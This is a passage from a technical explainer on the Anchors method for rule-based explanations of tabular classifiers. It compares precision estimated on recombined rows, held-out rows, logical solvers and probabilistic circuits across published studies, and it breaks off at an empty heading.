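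*Hide&Seek* (2026) raised the correlation from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and recorded how often each method picked out a "switch" column, which determines which of the other columns matter. Higher correlation went with better scores. LIME found the switch in 18% of cases at a correlation of 0 and 88% at 0.9, and SHAP rose from 81% to 97%. The figures come from single runs and can change sharply between steps. For example, another method, INVASE, scored 6% at a correlation of 0.1 and 72% at 0.2. The score also doesn't penalise flagging irrelevant columns, so it doesn't measure the fault that Amoukou and Brunel found in Anchors.

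Neither comparison includes Anchors, and there still seems to be no test of Anchors that varies the correlation. Such a test would need only a fixed formula, a few Gaussian columns and Alibi's default settings to compare sampled precision with real-data precision at each value of ρ.

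## Tests on real tables with held-out rows

Nobody can set the correlations in a real table, but such a table has rows that Anchors did not use, and these show directly how often a rule holds. The test works as follows:

1. Split the table into training, validation and test rows, and train the model on the training rows.
2. Run Anchors on the model's predictions for validation rows. It builds and checks its rules on recombined rows as usual.
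3. For each rule, find the test rows that meet it.
4. Count the share of these rows to which the model gives the same label as the explained case.

The test rows are whole records from the data distribution, so the share in step 4 estimates the rule's real-data precision. Recombination affects which rule the search returns, but not how that rule is scored.

The precision estimate for a single rule can be very rough. If a rule has 1% coverage and the test set has 1,000 rows, about ten rows match. Even if the model gives all ten the expected label, the formula used in the search gives a lower confidence bound of only 0.74. Studies therefore average precision over many rules.

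### Nine pairs of tables and models

In their 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran this test on Adult, the table of released prisoners and the Lending Club loans, with three models each. They called it a test with simulated users because it imitates someone who applies a rule whenever its conditions hold and otherwise makes no prediction. The target precision was 95%. Average coverage is in brackets.

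| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.6% (10.7%) | 96.2% (9.7%) | 95.6% (7.6%) |
| Released prisoners | 95.8% (6.8%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 93.4% (1.1%) |
| Lending Club | 99.7% (28.6%) | 99.3% (28.4%) | 96.7% (16.6%) |

Seven of the nine averages reach the target, and the lowest misses it by 1.6 percentage points. A simulated user who applied LIME's explanations to every test row was right only 65.7% to 81.0% of the time.

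This is the best evidence that recombination often does little harm to precision on ordinary tables. The results for the released prisoners matter most, although they are the lowest. The sampled precision of a rule with 28% coverage cannot be badly overstated, at least if the rule fixes single values, because real matching rows make up 28% of its test rows. At 1.1% coverage, almost any failure rate could go unnoticed in the sampled precision. The neural network's rules for the released prisoners were that narrow, and they still held for 93.4% of matching test rows on average.

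The shortfall from 95% may understate the error. The search accepts a rule only when the lower confidence bound on its sampled precision passes 0.95, so the sampled precision is usually higher than that. If sampled precision averaged 98% for the neural network on Adult, the precision of 95.6% on held-out rows would mean an error of 2.4 points, even though the rules meet the 95% target. The paper doesn't report the average sampled precision, which is needed to calculate the error.

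Results also depend on the choice of tables. In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test on Adult and a table of hospital readmissions, and their rules were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. They noted that the models behaved simply in large parts of both tables, which favored their method.

*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) also reports that all Anchors explanations in its comparison had a precision above the 0.95 threshold. This is evidence about real cases only if the precision was measured on real rows, because Anchors is designed to accept only rules whose precision passes the threshold by its own estimate.

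### Precision and length on three more tables

Amoukou and Brunel compared Anchors with their Sufficient Rules on three tables: COMPAS (6,167 criminal defendants), NHANES (8,593 people in a US health survey) and an IBM table of 1,470 employees, some of whom left their jobs. They trained a random forest on three quarters of each table, explained its predictions for cases in the remaining quarter and measured how well each rule carried over to other unseen cases.

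| | Precision | Average coverage | Average number of conditions | Longest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Anchors | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.83 | 11 |
| COMPAS, Sufficient Rules | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 7 |
| NHANES, Anchors | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1.80 | 16 |
| NHANES, Sufficient Rules | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.30 | 7 |
| Employees, Anchors | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 21 |
| Employees, Sufficient Rules | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 9 |

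The paper's text gives slightly different lengths for the longest Anchors rules, 12 for COMPAS and 23 for the employees.

The precision figures are close, and the largest gap is three points, on COMPAS. It's unclear whether Anchors missed its precision threshold there, because the paper does not state the threshold for these three tables. It recommends 0.9 in general and used 0.95 for the half-moons.

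The tie on the employee table is weak evidence about recombination. An average of 0.82 conditions means that at least 18% of the Anchors rules had no conditions. The true share was probably much higher, since some rules were very long and the average coverage was 0.74. An empty rule passes when the model gives nearly everyone the same label, and only about 16% of the employees in this table left. The software tests the empty rule on whole real rows, so recombination cannot affect it.

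Amoukou and Brunel conclude that marginal sampling still lets Anchors find accurate rules with high coverage, "but at the cost of optimality", meaning that the rules are longer than necessary. For NHANES they list how many rules had each length:

| Conditions | Anchors | Sufficient Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 704 | 775 |
| 2 or 3 | 198 | 197 |
| 4 or 5 | 34 | 21 |
| 6 or more | 55 | 4 |

On this table, most rules from both methods are short, but a few Anchors rules are very long. The 55 longest Anchors rules make up 5.5% of the total but contain 27% of all the conditions. Without them, the average Anchors rule would have 1.41 conditions, close to the 1.35 of Sufficient Rules.

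Both methods explained predictions of the same forest, so difficult predictions alone do not account for the difference. But the methods differ in more than their sampling. Sufficient Rules need no bins and can use only ten preselected columns, while Anchors could use all 27 in the employee table. Amoukou and Brunel say that ten columns were always enough to reach a probability of 0.9 on real tables, so the limit did not stop their method from finding rules. But it makes the comparison of the longest rules less fair, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the extra length comes from recombination.

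### Stability

In another test, Amoukou and Brunel took 100 cases from each table and made 50 copies of each case, adding random noise too small to change the prediction. They then counted how many different rules each method returned for the copies.

| | COMPAS | NHANES | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 10 | 6.83 | 14 |
| Sufficient Rules | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Anchors still returned an average of seven different rules for the same COMPAS case when no noise was added. So most of the variation on COMPAS comes from the random draws in the search, not from the changes to the case.

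A search that sampled whole matching rows would also vary from run to run, because it would still compare candidates on a limited number of draws and stop once they were within the tolerance. Recombination may increase this variation when several columns record the same fact, because the next condition added can then depend on chance. The test counts two rules as different even if they differ by a single condition, and it gives no precision for the alternatives. A user who gets seven different rules for the same person has reason to doubt that any of them is *the* explanation, but all seven could hold for 95% of matching people.

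### The same conditions, combined on real rows

A comparison on 12 public tables comes closer to isolating the effect of the made-up rows. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, first ran Anchors on the predictions of boosted trees. They then pooled the conditions from all its rules and searched real rows for combinations that often occur with the same predicted label. Both sets of rules therefore use the same conditions, but Anchors combined them using recombined rows, while the other method used real ones.

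They scored the rules on separate calibration rows. If a rule matches n of these rows and the model gives the label in question to k of them, the estimated probability of that label lies between

k / (n + 1) and (k + 1) / (n + 1).

The score for each test row was the average lower bound, across the rules that applied to it, for the label the model actually gave. The rules from real rows scored significantly higher than those from Anchors.

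That result depends on coverage as well as precision. A perfect rule has a lower bound of 3/4 if it matches three calibration rows and 99/100 if it matches 99. The Anchors rules also had wider intervals, but only because some of them matched few rows, since the width is always 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration rows a rule matches. Alkhatib and colleagues also chose how strictly to filter the rules from real rows partly by those rules' uncertainty on the development rows, but they ran Anchors at a fixed threshold of 0.9. When they gave a score of zero to every test row that no rule covered, Anchors did significantly better, because its rules together covered more rows.

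The comparison is consistent with recombination making some rules too narrow. It doesn't show that their real-data precision was low.

### Adult under a learned distribution

Wang and colleagues found a same-decision probability of only 0.66 for Anchors on handwritten digits. They ran a similar test on Adult, again scoring the explanations under a fitted probabilistic circuit rather than on held-out rows.

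| Explanation | Same-decision probability | Average number of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, similar length | 0.97 | 2.17 |
| Wang and colleagues' method, one condition | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Anchors does as well here as a method that accounts for the dependence between columns. Its explanations are slightly less probable under the circuit, with a typical coverage of about 1.4% compared with 2.1% for the other method, so its extra point of precision may come from choosing narrower conditions.

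Three features of the experiment made it easier for Anchors to do well. Most people in Adult have a low income, so an explanation can be right for most of them while containing little information, whereas an uninformative explanation of a digit is right only half the time. Wang and colleagues also removed three of the 14 columns, which they don't name, to make another comparison feasible. If "relationship" or "marital status" was among them, the table lost one of its strongest dependences. Finally, a circuit that misses some of the dependence between columns generates rows closer to recombined ones, so the two kinds of precision agree more than they should.

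Still, the result fits the held-out precision of about 96% that Ribeiro and colleagues found on the same table with other models. Short Anchors rules on Adult are usually reliable by two different measurements.

### Rules with opposite predictions

Siala and colleagues found conflicts between anchors in all their repetitions of the 2018 experiments, which seems hard to reconcile with good average precision. They generated anchors for every validation case. The table shows what share of all pairs with different predictions conflicted.

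| | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released prisoners | 0.31% | 0.25% | 7.81% | 0.52% |
| Lending Club | 2.47% | 1.18% | 9.38% | 1.07% |
| Adult | 4.03% | 3.27% | 7.86% | 3.61% |

A small percentage of conflicting pairs can still be a large number. For the neural network on Adult, Anchors produced 597 rules, and 3,212 pairs of them conflicted. The highest percentage comes from a set of only 50 rules, where 54 of 576 possible pairs conflicted.

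Two rules can each have a precision of 0.95 and still conflict over some real people, which would be impossible if both had a precision of 1. For example, two rules on the Adult table that each cover 9.7% of rows, the average for boosted trees, could conflict over almost 1% of rows, or about 290 people in 30,000, and both still be 95% precise.

Some overlaps may also contain nobody, since the solver doesn't check whether values in different columns can occur together. A conclusion about precision would require counting the real rows in each overlap and comparing that count with the number the two precisions allow.

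In the Lending Club results, logistic regression has the second-highest test accuracy of the four models (83.51%) but by far the highest share of conflicting pairs, while the neural network has the lowest accuracy (82.54%) and the lowest share. This does not fit Siala and colleagues' suggestion that models with better predictions get better anchors. The breadth of the rules may matter more. In the 2018 results, logistic regression had the widest rules on all three tables and the neural network the narrowest, and wide rules with few conditions are more likely to be compatible with each other. If so, the share of conflicting pairs partly measures how general the rules are, and generality is normally an advantage.

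When two rules conflict, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. However, in the comparison in *ReasonX*, the higher threshold gave longer Anchors rules with lower coverage.

### A rule with nine conditions

Siala and colleagues also recorded the longest rule for each model and table, which had between 12 and 17 conditions. The nine-condition rule for the blue-collar worker in the 2018 paper is of this kind. It says that the model predicts a high income if a person

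- lives in the United States, is white and is male
- is married and is listed as a husband
- is between 28 and 37 years old
- finished high school and has a blue-collar job
- has a low capital loss.

The rule leaves out only three of the 12 columns: working hours, capital gain and type of employer.

Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the rule's length to closeness to the decision boundary. That can explain the conditions on age, education and occupation, because real husbands differ in all three, and when the predicted probability is 57%, a small change for the worse is enough to reverse the prediction. But it cannot explain the conditions "male" and "married", because all real husbands are both.

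Recombination gives a reason to include "male" and "married" in the rule. Without them, the recombined rows would take sex and marital status from random people. About 40% of the people in the full Adult table are married men, so around half or more of these rows would describe a "husband" who is female or unmarried. If the model gives a lower probability to women or unmarried people, its probability falls below 50% for many of these rows and the seven-condition rule fails. Adding the two conditions prevents these contradictions.

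The search procedure supports this reading but doesn't prove it. Once Anchors has accepted a rule, it drops longer candidates that cover no more people, so it would have dropped the nine-condition rule if it had already accepted the seven-condition version. Either it measured too low a precision for the shorter version, or it never tried that version because it had added "male" or "married" by chance in an earlier round. Someone with the model could settle the question by removing those two conditions and measuring the rule's precision on recombined rows and on real husbands.

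### What the averages hide

An average precision can hide a few very bad rules. Suppose 95 of 100 rules have a real-data precision of 0.99 and the other five have 0.35. The average is 0.958, about the same as for the Adult models in 2018. The rule "diagnosed" in the hospital example, with a real-data precision of 0.20, would barely lower such an average. None of the studies with held-out rows reports the distribution of precision across rules or the share of rules below the threshold.

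The averages also give a lot of weight to easy cases. Each explained case counts once, so a broad rule that explains 300 cases enters the average 300 times, and broad rules are the ones that recombination can overstate least. Narrow rules for rare predictions enter only a few times each, and they match so few test rows that their individual scores are unreliable.

Even within one rule, the failures may all fall on one group, like the 37-year-olds in the earlier example.

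### Why rules get longer instead of less accurate

Held-out tests also miss cases where Anchors underestimates a rule's precision, because they score only the rules that Anchors returns. If a good short rule looks imprecise on recombined rows, Anchors rejects it and returns a longer one, which may be just as accurate on the held-out rows. The longer rule has unnecessary conditions and covers fewer rows, but you can't tell from its precision that a shorter rule would have been enough.

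An overstated rule does lower the held-out precision, because the search accepts it too early. Which error is more common depends on how the model uses the correlated columns. In Adult, being married, male and a husband tend to go together, and a model of income may well raise its prediction for each of them. Fixing one of these columns and taking the others from random people then makes the prediction less stable than it is among real husbands, so the rule looks less precise than it is. In the hospital model, by contrast, treatment usually follows diagnosis but cancels its effect on the prediction. Columns that record nearly the same fact seem more likely to push a prediction in the same direction. If so, overlong rules should be more common than overstated ones in ordinary tables.

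The error also tends to shrink as a rule grows, because each new condition leaves fewer columns to take from a random row. The nine-condition rule leaves only three, so its recombined rows differ little from real ones if enough people match the rule for the software to copy all nine values from one person. A search that starts with badly distorted precisions can therefore still end with a rule that is accurate but covers hardly anyone.

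The results above fit this pattern. Precision on held-out rows is usually within a few points of the target, while a minority of rules are far too long and coverage on COMPAS and NHANES is about a quarter lower than for Sufficient Rules. But binning, the greedy search and difficult predictions can also produce long rules. Held-out rows could help separate these causes. One could remove each returned rule's conditions one at a time and measure precision again on the real rows that match. If precision stays above 0.95 on real rows but falls below that on recombined ones, the sampler is why the rule needed that condition. None of the studies above reports this check.

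## Exact checks by logic and counting

Held-out rows show how often a rule holds for real cases, but not whether it has exceptions that appear in no row of the table. Someone who can read the model's internals can check for such exceptions without any rows, by writing the model as a logical formula and passing it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

### Searching for one counterexample

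*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checks rules for boosted trees by translating the trees into logic. Each path through a tree becomes a statement that if the tests on the path hold, the tree contributes the score in its leaf. Further statements add up the scores for each label, and the label with the highest total is the prediction. A solver then searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the rule but gets a different label from x. If the solver proves that there is none, the rule holds for every combination of column values.

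Their small example is a model that sorts animals into classes. For the pit viper, a snake, Anchors returned the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. The toad meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The solver can also repair a rule by starting from all the values of x and dropping one condition at a time, as long as no counterexample appears. For the pit viper, this leaves six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

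Ignatiev and colleagues then trained a model with 50 shallow trees per label on each of five tables and checked an Anchors rule for every distinct row.

| | Columns | Anchors rules with a counterexample | Conditions per Anchors rule | Conditions after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Released prisoners | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
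| COMPAS | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Lending Club is the exception, probably because its model is simple. The repaired rules have 1.4 conditions on average, so one or two columns usually determine the prediction. LIME had fewer failures than Anchors on the other four tables, but Ignatiev and colleagues set LIME to use as many features as an exact explanation needed, so its explanations were usually longer than those from Anchors.

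### Counting the inputs

A single counterexample doesn't show how common exceptions are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, therefore count them:

counted precision = (inputs that meet the rule and get the label of x) / (inputs that meet the rule).

They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all 1 or −1, because such a network translates directly into a true-or-false formula. The formula for Adult has about 50,000 variables, too many to count its solutions exactly, so they used a program that estimates the number. The program guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 80%, each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. They rely on earlier tests in which the observed error was only about 4%.

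For 300 cases from each table, Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The counted precision was much lower.

| | Average gap, all matching inputs | Average gap, inputs close to x |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Released prisoners | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending Club | 0.13 | 0.08 |

An input counts as close if it differs from x in at most half of the remaining features. The gaps are smaller among close inputs, but this is weak evidence about correlation, since a model's prediction tends to change less often near x anyway.

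### What a failed check means

Narodytska and colleagues describe their ratio as exactly the precision that Anchors defines. That is true only if every combination of values is equally likely, but Ribeiro and colleagues take the distribution D from data. Narodytska and colleagues write of one example that "any combination of features is a plausible sample", although its columns include "husband", "male" and "married", which are correlated.

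Both checks therefore ignore more of the data distribution than Anchors, which at least takes the remaining features from real rows. The count gives equal weight to a value found in one person in a thousand and a value found in half the population. The solver check rejects a rule if it finds a single counterexample, however unlikely that combination of values is.

Four small models show the effect. Three are from earlier examples: the hospital model, the model that requires both A and B, and the model that uses only the second of two identical columns. The fourth outputs "yes" when A is true and a warning flag is off. The flag is on for 1% of people and is independent of A.

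| Rule | Real-data precision | Sampled precision | Counted precision | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Diagnosed" | 0.20 | 0.984 | 0.50 | rejects |
| "A", model needs A and B | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 | rejects |
| "First", model uses the second | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | rejects |
| "A", model also checks the flag | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | rejects |

Neither check distinguishes the very bad rule in the first row from the good rules below it. In the last row, the features are uncorrelated and Anchors reports the right figure, but the count is off by 0.49.

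The same mismatch appears on real tables. The solver found a counterexample for 99.4% of the rules on the table of released prisoners, but in the 2018 tests, rules for boosted trees on that table held for 94.8% of matching held-out rows. On Adult, the two figures are 80.5% and 96.2%. The studies trained their trees differently, but both results could hold for the same model. A rule with a precision of 0.95 is expected to have exceptions, and a single exception is a counterexample. On the German credit table, a rule with two conditions leaves 19 columns free, so the solver has at least 524,288 combinations in which to find one.

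Wang and colleagues cite the solver results as a sign that methods like Anchors can be over-confident. They say a main reason is that these methods test the model on rows unlike the data. Their digit experiment is some evidence for that view, but the solver results are not, because the solver's check never uses the data distribution.

A passed check is more informative than a failed one, because if no combination of values breaks a rule, no real row does either. The 97% of Lending Club rules that passed therefore have a precision of exactly 1 on real data for that model.

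### Excluding impossible combinations

A logical explanation is a set of values from x that guarantees the prediction and contains no value that could be dropped. If the guarantee has to cover impossible inputs too, the explanation may need conditions whose only purpose is to rule those inputs out. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, remove this requirement. Let κ be a formula that is true for every possible input, and let φ mean that the model gives the label of x. Explanations that respect the constraint are the ordinary explanations of

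κ → φ.

This formula is true for every impossible input, so no impossible input can be a counterexample. The formula "κ and φ", which may look just as natural, makes every impossible input a counterexample and produces the longest explanations.

Suppose a model predicts a high income only for people listed as both "husband" and "male", and the constraint is that every husband is male.

| Husband | Male | Possible (κ) | High income (φ) | κ → φ |
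|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | true |
| yes | no | no | no | true |
| no | yes | yes | no | false |
| no | no | yes | no | false |

For a husband whose predicted income is high, the explanation without the constraint has to be "husband and male", because the second row is a counterexample to "husband" alone. With the constraint, κ → φ is true in both rows with a husband, so "husband" is enough and "male" is redundant. "Male" alone is not enough, because the third row describes a possible man with a low predicted income.

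Anchors would also add "male" here, because many of its recombined rows list women as husbands. Adding a second constraint, that husbands are married, would make "married" redundant too in any logical explanation that contains "husband".

Gorji and Rubin prove that constraints never make the shortest explanation longer. A set of feature values that guarantees the prediction for all inputs also guarantees it for the inputs that the constraints allow, and some of those values may then be unnecessary.

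### Constraints learned from data

Writing constraints by hand is slow, so Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract them from the training table by searching for if-then rules between columns that hold in every training row, such as "if husband, then married". With these constraints, the average length of the shortest logical explanations for boosted trees fell from 5.0 conditions to 2.8 on Adult, from 6.0 to 4.0 on data about released prisoners, and only from 2.0 to 1.8 on Lending Club.

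The constraints have the opposite effect on contrastive explanations, which give a smallest set of features that would have to change to flip the prediction. For boosted trees on Adult, these explanations grew from 1.1 features to 2.1. Changing "separated" to "married" may be enough to flip a prediction, but if the person is also listed as living outside a family, the constraints may rule out the new combination unless that entry changes too.

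They also repeated the solver check of Anchors on 62 versions of 24 public tables, first allowing every combination of feature values and then applying the learned constraints.

| Anchors rules without a counterexample | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations allowed | 24% | 14% | 7% |
| Learned constraints applied | 74% | 73% | 70% |

About two thirds of the failures disappear, because every counterexample in those cases was a combination that the learned constraints forbid. This is the clearest evidence that the earlier failure rates are a poor guide to real cases.

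The higher figures are probably overestimates, however. The method treats a combination as impossible if it is missing from the training table, but it may be missing only because it is rare. On average, each table yielded about 2,000 constraints, and each constraint held for about 99% of unseen rows. At those rates, an unseen row would break nearly 20 constraints on average, although the violations may be concentrated in a few rows or tables. Some of the excluded counterexamples could therefore describe real people. As a partial safeguard, the method can list the constraints an explanation depends on, so a reader can reject an explanation that relies on a false one.

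### Explanations that name unused columns

Constraints remove redundant conditions within an explanation, but they can also add redundant explanations, as *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows. In the earlier example, suppose a model ignores sex and predicts a low income for everyone who is not a husband. For a woman, "not a husband" explains the prediction. But if all husbands are male, "female" guarantees the same prediction, so it also counts as an explanation, even though the model doesn't use sex.

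The number of such explanations can be very large. In one of their constructions, the model uses only the last column, which is true exactly when about half or more of the other columns are true. With 21 columns, a case in which every column is true has one explanation that uses the last column and 184,756 that use ten of the others.

Cooper and Amgoud's solution is to discard an explanation if another valid one applies to all the same possible inputs and more. "Not a husband" applies to all women and also to unmarried men, so "female" is discarded. In the construction with 21 columns, only the explanation with the last column remains.

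This doesn't help when two explanations cover exactly the same inputs. If two columns are identical and the model uses only the first, a condition on either column has the same coverage. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest version keeps one of the two explanations without specifying which, so it may keep the one based on the column the model doesn't use.

Broader explanations can also be longer. Gorji and Rubin explain a prediction for a patient with a head injury, using a table with a separate column for each age group. One explanation includes "in the first age group", and another replaces this with "not in the sixth age group and not in the seventh". The second is longer but applies to more patients. Gorji and Rubin return both, whereas the coverage criterion would discard the shorter one.

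Comparing coverage also makes the computation harder. To check that a rule is sufficient, the solver has to search for one counterexample. To check that no broader rule is sufficient, it has to run a separate search for each broader rule. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define versions that check only the rows in a dataset. These are much faster and work for black-box models, but their guarantees cover only those rows. If the dataset contains a mouse and an eagle but no platypus, "feeds its young milk" can explain "mammal" and "lays eggs" can explain "not a mammal", even though a platypus does both.

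### Impossible and rare

A constraint can rule out a combination entirely, but it can't express that the combination is rare. In the table where B is true in 97% of cases with A, 15 people in 1,000 have A without B. "If A, then B" is therefore false as a constraint, and a logical explanation has to include both conditions. Someone could impose the constraint anyway and obtain the shorter rule "A", but the guarantee would not cover those 15 people. Even one data-entry error can make a constraint false. If the table lists one husband as female, for example, "husband implies male" no longer holds for every row.

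In the hospital, the only impossible combination is treatment without a diagnosis. The solver still rejects the rule "diagnosed" when that combination is excluded, because a diagnosed patient who receives treatment is possible and is a counterexample to the rule. It rejects the rule whether the hospital treats one of its 20 diagnosed patients, which gives a precision of 0.95 on the real data, or 19 of them, which gives 0.05.

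In Wang and colleagues' terms, a logical explanation must have a same-decision probability of exactly 1. They point out that this certainty often requires many features. The German credit rules, for example, grew from 2.2 conditions to 9.0 after repair.

Counting only the possible inputs does not solve the problem either. A can occur with or without B, so the counted precision of "A" stays at 0.50. Weighting each input by its probability would give the correct 0.97, but this requires a model of the data distribution, which a sampler also needs to preserve the correlations.

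## What happens when the sampler keeps the correlations

If recombination causes overstated and overlong rules, a sampler that keeps the correlations should fix both problems, even with the same bins and greedy search. It does in two of the earlier examples. In the hospital case, a search that draws whole diagnosed patients measures a precision of 0.20 for "diagnosed" and continues to the correct rule, "diagnosed and untreated". For the model that requires both A and B, the same kind of search measures a precision of 0.97 for "A" and can stop there. With a real table, nobody knows the conditional distribution, so every fix has to estimate it.

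### Scoring on real matching rows

The simplest repair is to test a rule only on the real rows that satisfy it, which would require the small change to Alibi's sampler mentioned earlier. The model would then never receive an impossible combination of feature values.

Few rows may match a rule, which makes its precision hard to certify. If the precision is 0.95, n independent matching rows all agree with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. So certifying a precision of 0.95 with 95% confidence takes at least 59 matching rows that all agree. If 98% of them agree, the confidence formula used in the search requires about 247. The table shows how many rows a dataset needs, on average, to supply that many matches.

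| Coverage of the rule | Rows needed if all matches agree | Rows needed if 98% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 450 | 1,900 |
| 2% | 2,950 | 12,350 |
| 1.1% | 5,400 | 22,500 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 247,000 |

In the 2018 experiments, the neural network's rules for released prisoners had an average coverage of 1.1%. Even a broad rule can fail in a small table. In the example with 1,000 rows, "A" holds for 485 of 500 matching rows, but the lower confidence bound is just under 0.95.

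These numbers apply to a single rule chosen in advance. A search that tries 1,000 candidate rules on the same rows will find some that pass by luck. Dividing the 5% error level among the candidates raises the minimum from 59 matching rows to 194. Another option is to keep some rows out of the search and use them only to test the rule it selects.

Changing the sampler without changing the search would also create a new error, because the search counts every draw as new information. If 20 rows match a rule and all agree, 100 draws with replacement give a lower bound of 0.97, although 20 distinct rows support only 0.86. In the extreme case, a rule that matches only the person being explained gets a perfect score. To avoid this, the search would have to count distinct rows, but many unusual predictions would then have no certifiable anchor.

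### The number of rows an audit needs

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much data an outsider needs to check a company's explanations. The auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's prediction and an explanation, and cannot query the model further. An anchor's "local loss" is one minus its real-data precision. The auditor must estimate what share of the explanations have a local loss above some limit γ, such as 0.05.

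The answer depends mainly on λ, the smallest coverage of any explanation. For any auditor with fewer than roughly 1/λ rows, there are models and explanations on which the estimate is likely to be wrong. This holds even when every explanation consists of a range for each column and a single label, which is the form Anchors uses for numeric data. The paper also gives a procedure that succeeds with about

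1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

rows, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the relative error allowed in γ, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share. For λ = 0.011, γ = 0.05 and ε₁ = 0.1, the second term is about 3.6 million. It is so large because the auditor has to distinguish losses of 4.5% from losses of 5.5% across many explanations, whereas the figure of 5,400 rows is for one rule without any observed failure.

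The negative result is less alarming for tables than the paper's title suggests. Its proof assumes that λ is below ε₂², and the theorem requires ε₂ to be below 1/48, so it applies only to explanations with coverage below about 0.04%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect Anchors to be auditable on tables with few columns, because the method looks for rules with high coverage.

In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study the task of predicting the average label in a region around each case. They prove that this can be impossible even for someone who knows the classifier exactly, because the average also depends on the data distribution. For example, someone could know the hospital model's formula but not what share of diagnosed patients receive treatment.

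For a region with coverage of at least λ, the paper's method has an expected squared error of at most 7/(2mλ) with m sampled rows. The method usually averages the labels of the sampled rows inside such a region, which is the same as scoring a rule on real matching rows. The bound is loose. With 59 expected matches, it allows a typical error of 0.24, while the ordinary binomial formula gives 0.03 at a precision of 0.95. But the error in both formulas depends on the number of matching rows, and the paper's lower bound shows that no method can avoid this dependence for every distribution, so doing better requires assumptions about the data.

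### Filling up with near matches

*DTOR* (Crupi, Regoli and colleagues, 2024) uses rules to explain why an anomaly detector flags a record. Crupi and colleagues object that the Anchors sampler breaks correlations, but they also find that too few real rows often match a rule to test it on those alone. To build a test set of N rows, they start with the real matches, then add rows that miss one condition, then two, and so on, overwriting the values that don't fit. If these run out, they generate the remaining rows as Anchors does. The method makes the modest assumption that rows which almost meet a rule resemble rows which do.

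The result can depend heavily on N. The hospital has only 20 diagnosed patients, and the rule "diagnosed" has a single condition, so there are no near matches.

| Test rows (N) | Real matches | Estimated precision of "diagnosed" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.984 |

With 100 rows, the estimate is low enough to reject the rule at a threshold of 0.95, but still far from the true value. The published pseudocode also overwrites the rule columns of the real matches. For a numeric column, it picks the replacement from six values, including the minimum and the median, so a person's exact age is no longer tied to the rest of the record.

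Crupi and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on seven tables. For one type of detector, their rules had an average precision of 0.89 to 0.96, against 0.16 to 0.99 for Anchors on the six tables where it finished. This is weak evidence about the effect of the sampler, because their rules came from a decision tree, not from the Anchors search. They also ran Anchors with a precision threshold of only 0.5, and for this detector it gave a valid rule for fewer than one case in ten.

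### Probabilistic circuits

The probabilistic circuits of Wang and colleagues model the joint distribution of all columns. The smallest parts of a circuit each describe one column. Product nodes combine columns as if they were independent, and sum nodes mix several such combinations with different weights. The dependence between columns comes from the mixing. The hospital needs only two components:

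| Component | Weight | Share diagnosed | Share treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0% | 0% |

To sample patients who meet the rule "diagnosed", the circuit multiplies each weight by that component's share of diagnosed patients. This gives 0.02 and 0, which it rescales to 1 and 0. It then draws the treatment column from component 1, so 80% of the sampled patients receive treatment and the rule's precision is 0.20, the correct value. A real circuit has many layers, but the time to compute a rule's probability grows only in proportion to the circuit's size.

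The circuit can condition on a rule exactly, but Wang and colleagues still have to estimate the same-decision probability by sampling. Drawing 10,000 conditional samples takes about one second. Their search instead maximises the expected prediction, which they can compute exactly for decision trees. Under the bound given earlier, a high enough expected prediction guarantees a minimum same-decision probability, but the requirement is demanding. With a decision threshold of 0.5 and a maximum score of 1, guaranteeing a same-decision probability of 0.95 requires an expected prediction of 0.975.

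All of this assumes that the circuit describes the data accurately. The software also accepted only binary columns, so a user would first have to recode ages and incomes as yes-or-no values.

The circuit method took less time than Anchors on the handwritten digits, so running time was not the main obstacle. Anchors averaged 454 seconds per explanation. Using 16 processor threads, the circuit method took 45 seconds for explanations of the same size and 347 seconds for explanations with up to 30 pixels. But the circuit method also changes what the search maximises, so its higher scores cannot be credited to the sampler alone.

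### The projected forest

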